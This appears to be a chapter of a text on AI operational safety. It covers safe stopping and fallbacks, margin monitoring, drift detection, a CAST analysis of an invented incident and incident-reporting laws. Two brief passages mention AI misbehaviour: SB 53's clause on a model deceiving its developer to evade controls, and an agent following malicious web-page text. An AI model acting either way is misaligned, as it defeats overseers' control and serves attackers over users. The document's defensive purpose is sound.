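Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier may abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because there is usually little other traffic, so sending the aircraft round again is almost always safe. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. An organisation can let anyone stop an operation without permission if stopping is safe under its own operating conditions. Otherwise, it has to plan alternatives to stopping in advance.

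Suppose the hospital pharmacy's dose-checking model becomes unreliable. The pharmacy handles 600 prescriptions an hour, but its six pharmacists can check only 60. If it holds every prescription until a pharmacist has checked it, patients miss their medicines. If it carries on as before, dangerous doses may get through. The pharmacists could instead check only the drugs that can kill quickly in overdose. If those make up 8 percent of prescriptions, they would have 48 an hour to check. The other 552 would go out without a pharmacist's check, so the pharmacy needs to limit how long it works this way.

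| Situation | Choice | Example | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping is safe | Stop | An agent that pays refunds | A tested switch that anyone on duty may use |
| One unit can stop safely, but many stopping together would cause harm | Stop a few at a time, out of the way | Driverless taxis in a blackout | Safe places to stop, and a limit on how many use each street |
| Stopping becomes dangerous after a while, and a simpler method covers the most important cases | Degrade | The hospital pharmacy | A list of those cases that staff can handle, and a time limit |
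| Stopping everything is dangerous, but only one part is unreliable | Turn off that part and continue with the rest | An insulin pump that returns from a model's doses to a fixed dose set by a doctor | Separate controls for each part |
| Stopping is dangerous at once, and no simpler method exists | Continue only until stopping is safe | An aircraft that heads for the nearest suitable airport | Enough fuel, power or staff to get there |
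| Nobody can tell whether the system's information is correct | Choose the safest action that staff can still reverse | A factory that holds its machines at a low, steady speed while staff check the sensors | An independent measurement |

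## Watching the margins and learning from incidents

Stopping a system or switching to a fallback helps only if somebody notices the trouble in time. Most organisations watch accuracy and uptime (the share of time a service is available). Both can look normal until the system fails, because they measure how well it works today, not how much more conditions could change before it stops working.

The hospital pharmacy's six pharmacists can decide 60 flagged prescriptions an hour. Suppose the hospital opens new wards during the year, so the model flags more prescriptions. A weekly software restart leaves ten cases waiting.

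| Month | Flagged per hour | Spare capacity per hour | Model's accuracy | Decided within half an hour | Time to clear the ten waiting cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30 | 30 | 98% | 100% | 20 minutes |
| April | 45 | 15 | 98% | 100% | 40 minutes |
| July | 54 | 6 | 98% | 100% | 100 minutes |
| September | 58 | 2 | 98% | 100% | 5 hours |

At 62 an hour the queue would never clear. A manager who tracks only accuracy and punctuality would see no reason to worry in September, even though the recovery time has already grown fifteenfold.

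### What to measure instead

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity in the busiest hour | It shrinks from month to month | It assumes that people work as fast as on a quiet day |
| Queue length and the age of the oldest case | The queue takes longer to empty | In a large team, both stay low until the load is close to capacity |
| Share of cases the fallback handles | It rises, although customers notice nothing | A share of zero may mean that the fallback no longer switches on |
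| Agreement between supposedly independent checks | It changes in either direction | Two checks also agree when both are right |
| Recovery time after a small disturbance | It gets longer | Only disturbances of similar size are comparable |

Uptime figures count a request as a success even if a fallback answered it. If a company's fallback model provider handled 0.1 percent of requests in January and 3 percent in June, its main provider is failing 30 times as often, but uptime may not have changed.

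Falling agreement between two checks suggests that one of them has changed, but rising agreement can also be a bad sign. If two fraud models have agreed on 92 percent of doubtful transfers for a year and then suddenly agree on 99 percent, one supplier may have switched to the base model the other uses.

These measures cover only the margins that somebody knows about. Waymo, for example, added its alert for surges in requests after the San Francisco blackout. Monitoring only the model also misses many failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), a study of incidents at Microsoft, found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in language-model services. People still notice many problems that monitors miss. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of generative AI cloud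 services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Staff and customers therefore need an easy way to report that something looks wrong.

### Critical slowing down

Some systems recover from disturbances more slowly as they approach a tipping point, where a small change would move them into a different state. In 2009, Marten Scheffer and colleagues presented this effect, called critical slowing down, as a possible early warning for many kinds of system.

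A first-order autoregressive model, in which each value depends on the previous one, describes it simply:

```
x(t+1) = φ × x(t) + noise
```

Here x is the system's distance from its normal level, and φ is the share of that distance that remains one step later. If the noise has variance σ² and the variance V of x has settled, then V = φ²V + σ², which gives

```
V = σ² / (1 − φ²)
```

| φ | Share of a disturbance left after ten steps | Variance of x, as a multiple of the noise variance |
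|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 50 |

The noise is the same in every row, so the variance grows because old disturbances have not died out when new ones arrive. Autocorrelation, the correlation between each value and the next, equals φ in this model, so it rises too. An analyst who can't disturb a system can therefore look for rising variance and autocorrelation in its records.

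The method has worked in controlled experiments. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes yeast and cyanobacteria that recovered more slowly as experimenters moved them towards collapse. It also describes a lake that showed warning signals as researchers changed its food web by adding a predator, with a neighbouring lake as the control.

A single record without a control is much harder to interpret. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, took three records and fitted two models to each, one of a stable system and one of a system nearing a tipping point. They then simulated 500 series from each model and counted how many of the deteriorating ones an analyst would detect while accepting false alarms in 5 percent of the stable ones:

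| Record | Data points | Detected by rising variance | Detected by comparing the two fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Glaciation record from an Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

Rising variance was almost useless for two of the three records, because an alarm that rang at random in 5 percent of cases would also detect 5 percent of the deteriorating series. Using rising variance to detect 90 percent of them would have meant false alarms in 49 to 93 percent of the stable series. Detection may be even harder in real systems, because these simulations met the method's assumptions and real systems may not.

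Past cases in which warning signs preceded a collapse can also mislead. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), simulated systems that had collapsed by chance showed the same patterns as systems nearing a tipping point. Researchers who study only systems that collapsed will therefore find apparent warnings that had no predictive value.

Several kinds of abrupt change give no such warning at all:

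- A large shock from outside pushes a stable system over.
- A chance fluctuation does the same. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) concedes that nobody may ever be able to detect these changes in advance.
- Conditions change too fast for a trend to become visible.
- The system has a different kind of tipping point. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model population whose variance falls before it collapses.

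Many abrupt failures of AI systems probably belong on this list. A fixed limit, such as Cloudflare's 200 features, does not slow anything down as the system approaches it, and a large trigger can bring down a service in its vulnerable range without the service gradually weakening first. Feedback loops are better candidates, because a loop's factor corresponds to φ. But a lender that retrains its model every quarter gets four data points a year, so it would need ten years to collect the 40 in the simulated record.

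Not all false alarms are due to chance. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show early warning signals although they have no tipping point. Analysts also have to choose the right variable. *Time scale of resilience loss*, a study of water quality, notes that usually only a fraction of the measurable variables relate to the transition.

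All these tests concern living things or the climate. Engineers have an advantage over ecologists because they can disturb a computer service slightly and safely. If they pause one of 20 servers for ten seconds every night, they can time each recovery directly and collect 365 comparable measurements in a year.

### Drift detection

Drift detection compares recent data with data from a reference period and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. Engineers apply it to a model's inputs, such as customers' ages, and to its outputs, such as the share of cases it refers to staff.

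The invented bank shows why both inputs and outputs need alarms. When the share of transfers going to new accounts doubled from 4 to 8 percent, referrals rose only from 200 to 220 an hour. An alarm on the output would probably not have gone off, but one on the input would have done so while there was still time to act. In other cases the output is more revealing. In November 2025, Cloudflare's older software gave every request a bot score of zero, which a check on the scores could have caught within minutes.

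False alarms are common because a system has so many inputs. If the bank tests 200 inputs a day and each test has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, staff will get two false alarms a day on average and soon ignore them. Large samples can also trigger alarms for harmless changes. With 480,000 transfers a day, a change in the share from 4.0 to 4.1 percent is unlikely to be chance, but it is harmless. The bank should instead set the alarm according to the margin before failure. If a stress test has shown that the scores collapse at 9 percent, an alarm at 6 percent leaves time to respond.

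Drift detection has three important blind spots:

- The relation between inputs and outcomes changes. If thieves learn to imitate ordinary customers, the inputs look normal and the bank learns of the fraud weeks later, when victims complain.
- The change is slow. If the bank compares each week with the one before and ignores changes below one point, a rise of 0.1 points a week never sets off the alarm, but the share goes from 4 to 9 percent in 50 weeks.
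- Each input looks normal but the combination is new, such as large transfers late at night when both large and late transfers are common separately.

Language models are harder to monitor because their inputs and outputs are text. A team can ask the model the same questions every day and have a second model grade the answers. But the grades can shift when the grader's version changes, as happened to Yu and colleagues, so the team should keep that version fixed and have people grade a small sample too.

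### Why a single root cause is seldom enough

Richard Cook, an anaesthetist and safety researcher, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that it is wrong to attribute an accident to one root cause. Complex systems have many defences, so a serious accident needs several faults at once, each necessary but not sufficient alone. These systems also contain faults all the time and keep working, partly because people compensate for the faults. An investigator who looks for a flaw will therefore find one, whether or not it contributed to the accident. Anyone who knows the outcome will also overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand.

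Cook's argument still leaves some causes more important than others, because they are much easier to remove or contribute to many different accidents. An organisation with a limited budget should begin with those. The following invented incident shows how much the choice of method affects what an organisation does next.

An electricity company remotely cuts off customers who owe three months' payments. A language model first reads each customer's letters and outputs "yes" if somebody in the home depends on electrical medical equipment. A program takes those customers off the disconnection list, and a clerk approves the rest by 9 a.m. On an ordinary day the list has 412 names and the program removes 12. One Monday the model's supplier introduces a new version that outputs "likely" instead of "yes". The program recognises only "yes", so all 412 names stay on the list. The clerk approves them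 in 40 minutes. The disconnection stops one man's oxygen machine, and he spends a week in hospital.

### The search for the culprit

The company's procedure requires the clerk to read the letters of every customer over 70. The man was 74, and she had not read his. The investigator recommends a formal warning, a refresher course and a reminder to all clerks, and closes the case in two days.

The finding is true, because she could have prevented the injury by following the procedure. But she had about six seconds per name, and her replacement would have no more time.

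### The same incident with CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is Leveson's method for investigating accidents using the STAMP model. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) divides it into five steps. MIT (IC)3's *Cyber Safety* (2015) uses nine steps to analyse the theft of card data from the retailer TJX, including a separate one for changes over time.

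**1. Assemble the basic information.** The loss is an injury. The hazard is that the company cuts off a home that depends on medical equipment, so the constraint is that it must never do so. The investigators list the events, without judging them, and the questions those events raise, such as why the program removed nobody that day.

**2. Draw the control structure.** If the company has already done an STPA, the investigators can reuse its drawing, which Mylius counts as one benefit of doing the analysis. They should check the drawing against what people actually did.

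**3. Examine each controller's part in the loss.** For each one, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did and why that made sense at the time:

| Controller | Responsibility | Part in the loss | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Approve only safe disconnections | Approved all 412 | Had six seconds per name; the program had always removed protected customers first |
| Program | Remove protected customers | Ignored "likely" | Its programmers had only ever seen "yes" and "no" |
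| Software team | Keep the program and model compatible | Did not test the new version | The supplier's notice went to the purchasing department |
| Billing manager | Run disconnections safely | Set the 9 a.m. deadline | Her report covers debts recovered, not mistaken disconnections |
| Supplier | Warn customers about changes | Announced only that accuracy had improved | Did not know that a program depended on one exact word |

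**4. Looking for flaws in the structure as a whole.** The number of customers removed fell from 12 to zero, but nobody received that figure. Purchasing and software staff had no routine for sharing notices. The clerk's work had also changed from two years earlier, when the clerk had 100 names a day. A month before the accident, a woman had phoned because the company had cut the power to her dialysis machine. The call centre restored it within ten minutes and filed the call as a billing query.

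**5. Write an improvement programme.** Each recommendation gets an owner, a date and a test of whether it worked.

| Recommendation | Source | What happens if the supplier changes the wording again |
|---|---|---|
| Warn and retrain the clerk | Culprit search | The next clerk still has six seconds per name |
| Cut off a customer only if the answer is exactly "no" | CAST | Debt collection stops, but nobody loses power |
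| Halt the run if the program removes fewer than three customers | CAST | Staff investigate before 9 a.m. |
| Rerun old letters on each new model version | CAST | The software team sees the new wording before it matters |
| Record every urgent reconnection as a near miss | CAST | No direct effect, but staff learn of letters the model misreads |

CAST takes longer, and a long list of recommendations can leave the company without clear priorities. The company should start with the second row of the table, because it protects customers regardless of why an answer is unclear. The investigators also know the outcome, so they can exaggerate how visible the warning signs were, as happened in the search for a culprit.

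### CAST on a real AI incident

Walsh and Schulker applied CAST to the health-care model that used past costs as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals automatically enrolled patients in a programme of extra care if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to doctors. The engineers had limited knowledge of the medical and social context, the administrators approved a model whose workings they couldn't see, and none of them got feedback on how it performed in use.

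Walsh and Schulker caution that letting doctors make the final decision fixes the problem only if the doctors don't share the model's bias. In this case, the doctors trusted the model and showed a similar bias when they assigned patients. Walsh and Schulker recommend that the model predict a more direct measure, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and that hospitals publish anonymised results. They demonstrate how to use the method, but don't test whether its recommendations reduce harm.

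In a review of 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards covered every case. None of the losses or hazards was specific to AI, though the unsafe actions behind them could be. An organisation can therefore start from the hazards it already knows.

### Two further checklists

Macrae analysed 48 reports and other documents on the Uber crash and grouped the sources of risk under five headings: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning knowledge) and cultural. Investigators can turn each into a question. For the electricity company, they might ask:

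- Structural: which parts depended on the exact word "yes"?
- Organisational: who was supposed to pass on the supplier's notice?
- Technological: why did the program accept an answer it didn't recognise?
- Epistemic: what did the company not know about the model's mistakes?
- Cultural: could a clerk miss the 9 a.m. deadline without getting into trouble?

The headings come from one accident, so investigators should treat them as prompts and not as a complete list.

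*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. System and contextual factors give rise to cognitive errors, which are the most immediate cause of an incident. If an agent follows malicious text on a web page, for example, developers can screen its inputs better, block such pages, or both.

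All of this requires evidence, which can disappear quickly. An organisation should preserve prompts, the agents' actions, model versions, changes in permissions, and records of who approved what. Sidhu and colleagues warn that current agents' memory systems may not be good enough for tracing an incident, and that detailed logs of users' data endanger privacy.

### Who must report what

At the end of 2026, the main general AI laws in Europe and the United States require reports mostly for severe harm. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions and deadlines:

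| Law | Who reports | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

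According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has moved the EU's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. These dates need checking.

The electricity company would not have to report under California's law, because it doesn't develop frontier models. In the EU, the injury might be reportable if the law classes the system as high-risk. The disconnected dialysis machine was the best warning the company had, but it would not be reportable because the woman came to no harm.

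California's clause on deception covers some events before anyone is harmed, but other near misses mostly go unreported. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of AI near misses, although mature high-risk industries routinely collect their own. Collecting reports is not enough even in those industries, where *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (Energy Institute, 2026) notes that international regulators doubt organisations' ability to learn from incidents. It advises operators to decide clearly which incidents, including near misses, deserve an investigation.

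Public databases partly fill the gap. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and includes near misses, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects incidents from the news. Both depend on somebody outside the company noticing the problem. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) point out in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* that outsiders seldom know the exact cause, so experts have to infer the likely ones.

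Dependencies are especially easy to lose in these records. The European Commission's report form records the product's number and software version, and what went wrong with "the system". The OECD's framework does record whether several systems interacted, but Sidhu and colleagues consider how to report each system's contribution an open question. They also note that nobody has settled whether one model's failure in many places counts as one incident or many. If 50 hospitals report the same faulty model under 50 product names, a regulator may see 50 small problems and miss the shared supplier.

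An organisation can add the missing fields to its incident form without waiting for a law. It should record the exact model version and host, the source of each input, any change that another team or supplier made in the previous month, what the fallback did, and how many cases each reviewer had at the time. It should also record how much margin was left the day before the incident. If the same supplier or overworked team appears on several forms, the organisation has probably found a coupling that is missing from its drawing.
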